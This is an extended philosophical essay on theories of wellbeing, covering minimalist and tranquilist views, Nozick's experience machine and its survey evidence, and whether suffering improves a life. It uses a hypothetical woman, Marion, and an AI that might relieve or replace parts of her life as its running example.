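Suppose again that Marion has ten equally strong desires, four satisfied and six frustrated. On Fehige's view her score is minus six, since only the frustrated ones count. If an AI gave her ten new desires and satisfied them all, her score would still be minus six. This result is attractive because it explains what is wrong with manufacturing wants in order to meet them. But an AI that got her to drop the six frustrated desires would raise her score to zero, the highest anyone can have. Antifrustrationism therefore gives the AI a strong reason to remove difficult desires, even though it gives no reason to add easy ones.

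Fehige's account of preferences limits this a little. As Ajantaival notes, Fehige doesn't require people to be aware of what they prefer. Their preferences depend on the attitude they would have to a thing if they fully represented it to themselves. If Marion has just stopped thinking about her workshop, she may still prefer to have it. But if she could picture every detail of it and still not want it, then on this account she has lost nothing.

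### Minimalist views

Ajantaival groups these positions together as *minimalist* views of wellbeing, on which a thing is good for Marion only if it prevents or reduces something bad. Opposing views allow goods to make up for bads. Ajantaival objects that if enough good can make up for any bad, then a life with years of unbearable agony and enough pleasure is better than a completely untroubled one.

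This is a good argument against the claim that enough good can make up for any agony, but a much weaker argument that there are no positive goods. Marion could refuse to be tortured for a year in exchange for any number of concerts, yet happily put up with a cold seat to hear one. Ajantaival himself mentions philosophers who hold that nothing can make up for the worst suffering, and they can still accept that a concert can make up for a cold seat.

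He also appeals to introspection. Many people, he says, look for an experience that is the true opposite of suffering and can't find one. What they took for a feeling that was good in itself turns out to be relief from some discomfort or boredom. This is plausible for a cold drink on a hot day, but less so for Plato's examples in the *Philebus*, such as a pleasant smell that someone had not been missing. A minimalist can reply that the person was slightly uneasy without noticing. That may sometimes be true, but if every pleasure counts as evidence of an unnoticed discomfort, introspection can no longer support the theory.

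### Why a minimalist would keep her friends

A minimalist still need not tell Marion to sit in an empty room. Ajantaival reproduces the philosopher Simon Knutsson's long list of troubles that a completely undisturbed person would not have. The list includes boredom, loneliness, longing, feeling unloved and feeling that life is meaningless, and Marion would soon experience most of these in an empty room.

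Epicurus called friends by far the most important means to lifelong happiness and valued the security they bring. He valued the study of nature because it cures superstitious fear, and he accepted that people who had never feared the heavens or death, and who understood the limits of pain and desire, would not need natural science. A modern minimalist can say that Marion's repairs keep her from feeling useless and save a cellist from losing his instrument. Even pleasure can be useful, since it can stop a person from starting to crave something else. Ajantaival prefers to call these values "relational", because "merely instrumental" makes a friend sound like a disposable tool.

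The change of name doesn't remove the difficulty. People need friends to keep loneliness away because, so far, little else does it as well, but we can suppose that an AI does it perfectly for Marion. If friendship gave her only freedom from loneliness and fear, she would lose nothing by exchanging her friends for a machine that kept her equally calm. Ajantaival adds that a life can be worth living for the good it does overall. That explains why Marion's life matters to her father and her customers, but not why having friends is good for her.

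Some minimalists have a better answer because they think things other than suffering can be bad for a person. Magnus Vinding treats a lack of autonomy as bad for a person in itself, and a minimalist can also count false beliefs, manipulation and unfinished projects as bad. Replacement might then be bad for Marion even if she never minded it. But a minimalist who says this can no longer claim that the absence of suffering is enough for a good life.

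The disagreement with ordinary objective list theorists also becomes smaller than it looks. Suppose one theorist scores autonomy as a good from zero to ten, and another scores its absence as a bad from minus ten to zero. They will rank the relief, replacement and direction versions of Marion's life in the same order. They disagree about whether any life can rise above an untroubled one, and perhaps about whether it is good to create new lives. (The translation works less well for knowledge, which has no obvious maximum from which to count down.)

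### Cicero's man who isn't thirsty

In the second book of *De Finibus Bonorum et Malorum*, Cicero replies to Torquatus that there are three states of feeling: pleasure, pain, and the absence of both. He thinks everyone knows this, and he takes himself to be in the third state as he speaks. He asks whether a man who mixes a drink for someone else, without being thirsty himself, feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus complains about quibbling and won't answer, but Cicero wrote both parts, so we shouldn't read much into the refusal.

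An Epicurean could have answered that the two men feel different kinds of pleasure, and that the one mixing the drink enjoys the static kind if nothing is bothering him. Cicero may also be wrong to call his own state neutral. Knutsson argues that people are rarely, if ever, completely undisturbed while awake. If so, Cicero's state is one of mild trouble, which would explain why it seems to fall short of the best.

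That reply still doesn't show that freedom from pain is a pleasure. But a defender doesn't need that claim, as Cicero points out. Hieronymus of Rhodes also thought that the best life was one without pain, and he never called painlessness a pleasure. Today, Lukas Gloor proposes a similar view, which he calls tranquilism. He defines a craving as a visceral need to change one's present experience, and he holds that an experience is bad for a person only if she has such a craving. On this view, a contented person without pleasure is doing as well as anyone can, because from her own point of view nothing is missing.

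Cicero also argues against Hieronymus that if pain is an evil, "to be without this evil is not enough to constitute ...". He thinks we should measure happiness by the good that people attain. He looks for that good in action or contemplation, which he thinks human beings are born for, as horses are born to run. A tranquilist will reasonably reply that this assumes what is in dispute. The comparison with horses is an early form of perfectionism, and it will not persuade someone who doubts that running is good for a horse that prefers to stand still.

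Cicero's argument about motivation is stronger. Epicurus had argued that pleasure must be the highest good because newborn animals seek it. Cicero replies that they seek the active kind of pleasure, since merely not being in pain gives a creature no impulse to do anything. This weakens Epicurus's argument and raises a practical worry about whether Marion would be motivated to act. Gloor can reply that a craving differs from a goal that someone adopts on reflection. Marion could go to the workshop because a cellist needs her, without first feeling restless at home. Some people seem to act this way on good days, but it is uncertain whether anyone could do so for decades, and boredom is an obvious threat.

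### Pearce's alternative

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering without weakening people's motives. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, first published online in 1995, he proposes using genetic engineering and other biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. He thinks the difference between feeling better and feeling worse motivates us, so nobody needs to feel bad. Suppose Marion's days now range from minus five to plus five, and after the treatment they would range from ten to twenty. A spoiled repair might drop her to eleven and a good one might lift her to nineteen, so she would still have a reason to try again. The drop could also serve as a warning, as pain does now.

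Epicurus thought no state was better than painlessness, but Pearce wants everyone to live in states far better than that. Even if biotechnology could do all that Pearce hopes, we would learn only that a person can have many other goods without suffering, not that the absence of suffering is enough for a good life.

A tranquilist might ask what Marion feels when she drops from nineteen to eleven. If she badly needs to get back to nineteen, she has a craving and is suffering after all. If she doesn't, it is less clear why the drop would motivate her. Pearce could answer that people often move towards something better without feeling deprived. Someone enjoying a walk may turn uphill for the view although she was content on the lower path. This seems true to ordinary life, and it is more of a problem for the tranquilist than for Pearce, because if the walker gained something by climbing, she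 did so without having lacked anything before.

### The mollusc and the oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus is sure that he would need nothing else if he could spend his life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Socrates points out that without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true belief, he would not remember yesterday's pleasures, expect tomorrow's or even realise that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates calls this the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no reply.

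O'Reilly argues in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures* that the animal is more likely to be a jellyfish and that Socrates means the comparison as more than an insult. On her reading, Plato thinks a creature must have some kind of mind to register a change in one part of its body as pleasure, so a life of pure pleasure without thought would contain hardly any pleasure.

If O'Reilly is right, the jellyfish example is not a problem for Epicurus. He can say that people need thought in order to have pleasure, but that thought is not a separate good. He rated prudence above philosophy because it teaches us which pleasures to choose. The example is harder for a tranquilist, because a jellyfish that registers nothing has no wish for anything to change, and so its condition is perfect by the tranquilist's standard.

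Socrates then offers the opposite life, with complete wisdom and memory but no pleasure or pain, and Protarchus doesn't want that either. This is the closer test, because nobody living such a life would suffer. Epicurus would say that such a life is impossible, since a conscious person without pain is already enjoying herself. Those who have dropped that claim but still think the absence of suffering is enough have to say that Protarchus is mistaken, perhaps because he pictures a numb or dreary existence, which would not be free of trouble.

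Roger Crisp's example of the long-lived oyster is no problem for Epicurus, because he doesn't add up pleasure over time. He held that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time for someone who measures pleasure by reason, so a million years of faint contentment would be no better than one complete human life. Minimalists don't add up pleasure either. On their view, an untroubled hour and an untroubled century have the same value, because neither contains anything bad.

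But minimalists who count only suffering do worse when comparing the two lives. In Crisp's original version, the soul can choose between the oyster's life and that of the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn must have had toothaches and disappointments. If only suffering counts, the oyster's life is better than his even without the extra centuries. A minimalist may suspect that we favour Haydn because of what his music has done for other people. But if nobody had ever heard his music, many people would still choose his life for themselves, even though it would seem less important.

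### A painless blank

Gloor counts dreamless sleep and unconsciousness among the best possible states, because nobody in them wants anything to change. Someone in these states feels nothing, whereas the oyster at least feels something. On this view, a happy year in which Marion has no migraines and plays the cello well is at best as good for her as a year in a painless coma.

Epicurus doesn't have to accept this. He thought good and bad require sentience, so a sleeper who feels nothing has no pleasure, static or otherwise. But he can rank the happy year above the coma only if being awake and free from pain is itself a pleasure, which Cicero disputed.

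Ajantaival offers minimalists three replies. The coma would be terrible for Marion's father, so they don't have to recommend it. It would also frustrate Marion's plans, which minimalists such as Fehige count as bad for her even if she never wakes to find out. And if only experiences count, he says, replacing them with a blank is equivalent to never having created them, which few people find horrifying.

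The appeal to Marion's plans works as long as she has some. Fehige still has to say that a person who never wanted anything would be as well off as one who wanted a great deal and got all of it. The comparison with creation is less convincing. Marion already exists and is looking forward to next year. We can treat her coma as equivalent to never creating those experiences only if we have already decided that her looking forward doesn't count.

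Suppose, in a simpler case that leaves out her father and her plans, that Marion could spend a free Saturday evening in dreamless sleep or at a concert she would love. She isn't craving the concert, and neither choice will affect anyone else or any later day. Gloor's theory implies that the concert is no better for her than sleep, and that it would be worse than sleep if a draught in the hall bothered her at all. Most people would choose the concert and believe they had benefited from it. Gloor could say that they are still guarding against boredom or regret out of habit, even though the case rules out both. That might explain their choice, but it gives Marion no reason to think, when she comes home happy, that the concert did her no good.

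The minimalist has a much stronger case if she has a migraine that Saturday. The AI should then treat the migraine before it looks for tickets, and should not assume that a good enough seat could make up for the pain.

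## Do our reactions to the experience machine show that feeling good is not enough?

If the concert did Marion good, we can still ask what made it good for her. A hedonist will say that it was her enjoyment, and that a perfect hallucination of the concert would have done her just as much good. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tested that claim with a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine*. He supposed that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she thought and felt she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was actually floating in a tank. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and comes out briefly to choose the next two years. While inside, she believes it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay out for their sake.

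Nozick thought we would refuse, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has been in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine confines us to a world made by people, while many of us want to stay open to contact with something deeper.

His second version, from 1989, fills some gaps in the first. The person now enters the machine for the rest of her life and forgets having done so, and friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick also clarifies that he is asking whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He has no objection to a short spell in the machine. He adds an example without a machine, in which a man's life is full of satisfaction that depends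 on deceptions he never detects. His friends praise his art but snicker behind his back, and his children secretly detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child.

Nozick thought feelings mattered. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he says that we would not plug into "an anesthetizing machine either", which is a problem for anyone who thinks that feeling nothing, and therefore no pain, is among the best states a person can be in.

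### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

For decades many philosophers treated the machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a deductive version of the argument, which we can set out in four steps:

1. Most reasonable people value contact with reality for its own sake, as well as pleasure.
2. Whatever most reasonable people value for its own sake is good for people for its own sake.
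3. So contact with reality is good for people for its own sake.
4. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in that way, so hedonism is false.

The second step is the weak one because it goes from what people value to what is worth valuing. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks Nozick's word "matters" hides this gap because it has two senses. If I say it matters to me whether it rains today, I mean only that some of my hopes depend on the weather, but if I say philosophy is all that matters in life, I may be claiming that nobody's life goes well without it. A reader can agree that reality matters to her in the first sense without agreeing that her life would go worse without it.

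Nozick did not rely on that step. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. Our refusal to plug in would then be evidence of something bad about the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favours reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that connection to reality is good for them, so it probably is. This version is only as strong as the claim that no other explanation is better.

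In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) gives a shorter argument that doesn't mention anyone's choices: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. On his reading, Nozick never argues for the first premise, and asks what we would choose only to help us see that it is true. A hedonist who rejects the premise should then explain why so many people find it convincing.

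Silverstein suggests that people who want to keep track of reality tend to end up happier, which strengthens that desire, and that our judgements about wellbeing tend to follow our desires. Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive and those who cared about accomplishment probably hunted better. Bramble replies that neither explains how wanting something for oneself leads to judging it good for people in general. He also asks which judgements about wellbeing we could still trust. This question is awkward for hedonists because evolution explains our fondness for pleasure at least as easily.

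### What people say when asked

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student answered one of seven versions of the thought experiment. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter version, and 71 per cent of their participants preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most people who read these versions therefore chose as Nozick expected.

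The reasons people gave are less helpful to Nozick. About a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, but Nozick had ruled that out, and it is a moral reason rather than one about their own wellbeing. Weijers also set aside people who found the machine scary or unnatural, because he thought their imaginations were overactive. The encyclopedia fairly objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

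Philosophers don't seem to be better than laypeople at sticking to the story. The encyclopedia reports that in Guido Löhr's 2018 study, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality either resisted the story or added details to it, against 39 per cent of the laypeople. One philosopher, for example, explained that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a larger study of other thought experiments, which likewise found that framing affects moral philosophers' judgments. The question is still open, and Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers for another comparison in July 2026.

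### People who are already inside

People may also refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing for this bias by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Someone who refuses to plug in because she values reality should want to leave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked groups of 24 students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in a machine all along. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent of those told their real life was in a maximum-security prison said they would stay, as did 50 per cent of those told they were really a millionaire in Monaco. Of those told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent said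 they would stay.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the prison result, which makes the bias look stronger than it is, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down both reality and a great deal of money, which is hard to explain by a love of either reality or pleasure.

Status quo bias would explain why people chose to stay in De Brigard's machine, but so would attachment to other people. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving means losing everyone one knows, and it isn't obviously irrational to stay for that reason. In his survey, which covered two countries and included people who weren't students, 71 per cent chose to stay when leaving meant starting life anew. Smith also argued that someone filling in a survey can't take on the state of mind of a person who really faces the choice.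 If he is right, the objection applies equally to readers who agreed with Nozick after only imagining the machine.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested the point about relationships on American online workers. He offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but no real people, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact either way, and 68 per cent of this group thought they should accept.

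People seem to value reality largely for the other people in it. This is awkward for hedonists, because the simulated friends are at least as enjoyable as real ones, and the person in the machine would never know the difference. But a hedonist can reply that Weijers had also made reality lonelier, and therefore more painful. People who had felt depressed during the past week were also more likely to accept the machine, although Weijers warned that he had tested many variables like this without correcting for how many he tested.

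### The stranger with half a life in each

In his 2014 paper Weijers also tried to write a version in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now settle in one or the other. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5 per cent chose the machine. That is 42 of the 77 respondents whom Weijers mentions in a note. (Cosker-Rowland gives the number of respondents as 82, but 54.5 per cent of 82 is not a whole number of people.)

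A majority that small could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 16 per cent for Nozick's version could not. Weijers had earlier argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. In his later breakdown of the figures, that bias accounts for less than a third of the rise. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and making neither life the status quo added another 12.

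Cosker-Rowland noticed that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could choose it for him and still think that reality is good for people, just not as good as the extra pleasure. Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 online workers. This time 73 chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

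Participants in this study had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. This weakens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reason for dismissing the study, which is that it offered no box for "equally good", the hedonist's answer. The encyclopedia has a better objection, which it calls the freebie problem. Even someone who is nearly certain that hedonism is true should pick reality when she loses nothing by it, in case she is wrong. That could explain why most participants chose reality, but it doesn't fit their explanations very well, since most wrote that reality matters in itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another doubt about comparisons of this sort, because we may prefer the real life for the good it does in the world. Bramble's own reaction differs from the majority's. He finds it easier to believe that two lives which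 feel the same from birth to death are equally good than that someone halfway through her life would do best to plug in.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, thinks both sides have misread the answers. On his account, people are working out which option is better overall rather than reporting what is valuable. A person who values both pleasure and reality can refuse Nozick's offer, stay in the machine to avoid prison and recommend it to Boris without changing her mind about what is good. Stevenson also objects that the surveys had no "don't know" option. His account removes most of the apparent inconsistency, but Smith's point about relationships is also needed to explain why some students turned down Monaco.

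The surveys thus give hedonists a good answer to anyone who treats the machine as a decisive argument, but they give hedonism itself little support. If only pleasure mattered to people, they should have been indifferent when the pleasure was equal, and hardly anyone was. More recent work has not changed this much. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is on a machine that produces a constant heroin-like high, and only 5.3 per cent called it a good future that we should want, though that question is partly a moral one. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, returns to the reversed case, suggests that people may also refuse because they dislike risk, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find fulfilment there. But those users meet other real people, which nobody in Nozick's tank can do.

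### Someone who would like to plug in

Bramble concludes that the experience machine counts against desire theories as well as hedonism. Philosophers often say that desire theorists can explain why plugging in would be bad for most people, since it would frustrate their desires for real friends and real accomplishments. But on a desire theory, the machine would be good for someone who has no wish for contact with reality and would be delighted to plug in. Bramble says that we tend to think this person is making a mistake, and not just about what he wants.

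Bramble speaks of "rare individuals" who would welcome the machine, but 42 per cent of Weijers's online workers thought they should accept a place in one, and they presumably don't think they are mistaken. A desire theorist can say that such a person loses nothing if he really understands what he is giving up and still doesn't want it. This is harder to accept about a friend than about an anonymous respondent. People who can't accept it will probably also say that Marion has lost something when, after ten years of direction, she no longer wants to choose anything for herself.

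### The machine that gets results

Nozick expects people to try to repair his machine, and he imagines two further devices. The first is a *transformation machine*, added because nobody in the tank has much of a character. It turns a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be, provided she is still herself. Nozick is sure that we would not use it and then climb into the tank. The second is a *result machine*, added because nothing a person does in the tank makes any difference outside. It produces in the world any result she would have produced and makes her contribution to any joint effort. Nozick is most disturbed by these machines' "living of our lives for us", and he suggests that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

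*Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, a set of teaching notes, takes the result machine to include the other two, so that its user has wonderful experiences, an admirable character and real achievements to her credit, all without leaving the tank. But we can also imagine a result machine without the tank, and that is nearly what Marion has in the replacement version. She is awake and nobody is deceiving her. The cello exists, a cellist will play it on Friday, and she knows that a machine closed the crack. (An AI that invented customers for her would be running a small experience machine, and Nozick's complaints about illusion would apply to it.)

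We can therefore learn much less about Marion from the surveys than it seems. The experience machine takes away both contact with reality and real activity, so someone who refuses it may be objecting to the loss of either. Replacement takes away only part of Marion's activity. If people care about reality mainly because they don't want to be deceived or cut off from their friends, she loses very little through replacement, but if they care about doing things themselves, she loses a good deal, perhaps as much in that respect as she would in the machine.

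None of the experiments above used the result machine, but it would make a fairer test in one way. Moral concerns give people a reason to stay out of the tank, where they can't help anyone, but a reason to accept the result machine, which gets the cellist his instrument back nearly three weeks sooner. If people still felt that Marion had lost something, de Lazari-Radek and Singer could not explain that feeling by the good her work does for others.

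Status quo bias could still affect the answer, and we can check for it by reversing the case, as Kolber did. Suppose machines had always mended every instrument in Marion's town, and someone offered to switch them off so that she could spend three weeks repairing a cracked cello and spoil her first attempt. She might well decline. She might also accept, as some people take up pottery even though they can buy cheap plates, but the offer seems less clearly good for her than losing her workshop seems bad. Some of our unease about machines replacing her may therefore come from the fact that she already does the work.

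In the direction version, the machine comes even closer to living Marion's life for her. Nozick wrote in 1989 that a person in the tank would not make any choices, and that we want our choosing, among other things, to be real. Bramble replies that the machine could improve the options a person seems to have and let her choose among them. An AI could do the same with Marion's real options, for example by finding a workshop nearer to the museum, but then it would no longer be directing her.

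Weijers has some incidental evidence about whether choice matters. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (about 60 per cent) recommended it to Boris. In the 2012 version, people in the machine only felt as if they were making decisions, and 54.5 per cent of students recommended it. A six-point difference between groups of that size could be due to chance. Either these students didn't much mind whether Boris's choices were real, or they didn't notice one changed sentence in a long story.

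Relief from suffering is hardly like any of these machines. Without her migraines, Marion does more for herself and is in closer contact with the world than she was in a dark room. Her grief for her mother is different, because an AI could take it away without changing what she is grieving about. Hindriks and Douven tested a similar case by replacing the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a pill leaves a person's view of the world intact, so she gives up only feelings that suit her situation. Marion would still know that her mother was dead, but she would feel as cheerful as if they had just spoken on the phone. Nozick would have counted that as a loss, since he thought we want our important emotions to fit the facts.

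## Does suffering ever make a life better?

People who would hesitate to give Marion a pill for her grief may believe that suffering warns people of harm and pushes them to act, that it builds character or understanding, or that it is part of something good, as grief seems to be part of love. In each case, we can ask whether Marion could have the good without the suffering. If she could, an AI that gave her the good and spared her the suffering would be doing her a favour.

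### Pain as a warning

At sixty-six, a Scottish woman named Jo Cameron had a hand operation that usually leaves patients in a lot of pain, but she needed only paracetamol afterwards. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. She had broken her wrist without pain and had often cut and burned herself, sometimes noticing a burn only when she smelled it. Very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The researchers found her talkative, happy and optimistic.

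The likely cause is a pair of genetic variants that weaken an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron had about 70 per cent more anandamide in her blood than the four people the researchers compared her with. She also had memory lapses, such as losing a word mid-sentence. These may come from the same chemistry rather than from a lack of suffering, since blocking the enzyme can impair short-term memory in animals.

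Her case suggests that a person can do without nearly all pain and anxiety and still have a cheerful and active life. But pain would probably have been useful to her at least once, because her hip degenerated severely without hurting and had to be replaced when she was sixty-five. Her wounds also healed unusually fast, a protection other people would lack. And doctors noticed her only after she had reached her sixties in good health. They could not have studied someone with the same variants who had died young of an unnoticed injury.

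People who are born unable to feel any pain are usually less fortunate. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a report on SCN9A gene mutations, describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and later bit her tongue until it ulcerated, without distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because it didn't hurt, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and didn't X-ray the foot for weeks. *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a boy who had five painless leg fractures in two years. Injuries like these are one reason affected children live shorter lives, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*.

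Teaching and medical care can partly replace pain, however. The British girl had stopped biting her fingers by the age of five because adults taught her and reasoned with her. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in another case report, write that careful medical attention can lengthen these patients' lives. Brady argues that pain still makes us notice and respond to damage better than any feasible alternative. That is plausible for now because pain is very hard to ignore, whereas a carpenter with a warning light on her wrist might finish the shelf before looking at her hand.

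But what is feasible can change. If an AI could find an infection in Marion's hand before it starts to hurt, and reliably get it treated, she would no longer need pain to warn her. David Pearce's proposal to replace pain with smaller amounts of pleasure would be another way to warn her without pain. Even today, much pain is useless as a warning. Marion can only wait for a migraine to pass, and her back goes on hurting for years after she learns that something is wrong with it.

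### Loneliness as a warning

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, argue that loneliness is a signal too, like hunger or thirst. It gets people to call a friend they haven't seen for months or accept an invitation they would normally turn down, and makes them more willing to have a difficult conversation. An AI companion may soothe the feeling and so remove the motivation to do these things. The lonely person is then left with a companion that agrees with nearly everything she says, when a good friend would sometimes tell her she was wrong.

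A person can end hunger by eating or by taking an appetite suppressant, but only eating gives her body what it needs. An AI companion used to relieve loneliness could resemble either. For a minimalist who values friends only for keeping loneliness away, the companion is like the meal. Zohar and colleagues think that friends also provide correction, physical closeness and a shared history, so they see the companion as closer to the suppressant. Their article is a short argument, and they don't directly test whether people with AI companions see less of their friends.

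They make an exception for people who are alone through no choice of their own, such as an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, and say that denying her an AI companion would be cruel. The exception seems right, since a warning is no use to someone who can't act on it. Marion can act on hers, because if she misses her brother on his birthday, she may finally answer his letter. An AI that kept her from missing him could remind her about the letter, but she might then not particularly want to write back. Missing him may be more than a warning, because it may be part of wanting him back.

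### Nietzsche and Brady on character

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that what doesn't kill us makes us stronger. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he attacked people who wanted to abolish suffering. He argued that human beings had achieved greatness only through the discipline of great suffering, which he credited with their depth, courage and inventiveness.

Nietzsche was talking about greatness, and he had little respect for wellbeing as a goal. Even if he was right that suffering produces greatness, a great person's life may go badly for her. His historical claim is also hard to test, because nearly everyone in the past suffered a good deal, including the many people who never did anything great, and there was no untroubled group to compare them with.

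Brady's main argument is more careful. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it starts from the idea that virtues lead us to respond correctly to our circumstances. Some circumstances are bad, and suffering is the appropriate response to them. A virtuous person must therefore suffer, and if the virtues make a life good, some suffering is part of a good life.

Brady also argues that virtue can't develop without suffering. He thinks people become patient, brave and resilient by getting through hardship, and that illness or disability can teach them to adapt and to be close to others. Suffering also makes people stop and reflect, and he takes reflection to be the core of wisdom. Compassion, too, requires feeling some pain at other people's pain. Brady doesn't claim that suffering is enough to produce any of these virtues, and he accepts that a lot of it undermines them.

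A hedonist will object that courage is good for Marion only if it brings her pleasure or saves her pain. The reviewer asks instead whether a world that never needed compassion would be better than ours. She suspects it might be, but that its inhabitants would not be recognisably human. This is a weak defence of suffering, because people could be very unlike us and still be better off. We replace old wiring even though house fires give firefighters a chance to be brave, which suggests that the value of a virtue is not enough reason to keep the harm that calls for it.

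The relief version of Marion's life is nothing like that world, though. She would still have an old father, a brother who may not forgive her and a cello she could ruin. If she needs hardship to become patient or brave, she would have plenty without the migraines.

The reviewer also wishes Brady had said more about when suffering is valuable, a serious gap for anyone deciding what suffering an AI should relieve. A related complaint is that telling people their suffering is an opportunity adds to their burden. The writer Barbara Ehrenreich called this the tyranny of positive thinking. Brady agrees that some encouragement has this effect, but he replies that suffering is more likely to lead to virtue when people have support, and that we can admit how bad someone's situation is while helping her cope with it.

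### Growth that people report and growth that researchers measure

Whether people need suffering to become braver or wiser is partly a question for psychologists. Many have studied it by asking people whether they had grown after a terrible event. Between 58 and 83 per cent said yes in the studies cited in *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018). In the most common questionnaire, people rate how far they agree that, for example, the event brought them closer to others.

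Such a question is hard to answer accurately because the person has to judge how close she is to others now, remember how close she was before, and work out how much of the difference the event caused. In a 2009 study, Patricia Frazier and her colleagues measured people over time and found that reported growth was significantly related to measured change only for spirituality. Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* quotes researchers at a 2022 conference who called findings of such growth "largely illusory".

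Mangelsdorf and colleagues therefore left out studies that relied on people's own estimates of how they had changed. They combined 122 studies, with 98,436 participants, in which researchers had measured the same people at least twice. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of control over their surroundings tended to improve after major events, both good and bad. Relationships improved more after bad events, and the sense of control improved more after good ones. Meaning in life and spirituality did not improve after either.

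Many of these improvements may have had nothing to do with the events. Only 25 of the studies included a comparison group of people who had not been through the event, and only seven of 30 comparisons between the groups showed a significant difference. However, most of the comparison groups were poorly matched, and their members may have had crises of their own.

About half the studies also began after the event, which makes growth hard to distinguish from recovery. Suppose a man whose child has died withdraws from his friends and slowly comes back to them. He has recovered, but he has grown only if those friendships become better than before the death. A study that first measured him during his withdrawal would show an improvement in either case.

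The review is strong evidence against the idea that people in general need suffering to grow. It doesn't refute Brady, because the researchers mostly measured self-esteem and relationships, and someone can gain self-esteem without becoming braver or wiser.

### A few misfortunes compared with none

The best-known evidence that some hardship can be good for people comes from Seery, Holman and Silver's *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010). They asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 kinds of bad event had ever happened to them, including bereavement, divorce, assault and floods, and followed their mental health and life satisfaction for about two years. In general, people who had been through more did worse. But people who reported a few bad events were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than those who reported none, and recent misfortunes affected them less. Those with two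 to four events tended to do best.

Seery and colleagues suggest that manageable hardship teaches people to cope and gives them confidence that they can do so again. They add that faulty memory doesn't easily explain the result. Gloomy people may remember more misfortunes, but that would make people who remembered none look better off than those who remembered a few, and they looked worse off. People with no misfortunes were also no younger or more isolated than those with a few, and the pattern remained when the researchers took account of personality.

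The finding is still a correlation, and it depends on the 194 people who reported no bad events at all. They were 44 on average. It is unusual to reach that age without a bereavement, serious illness or family divorce, so some may have gone through the list carelessly. They did score lower on conscientiousness than people with two to four events. The count also gives a flood the same weight as the death of a child.

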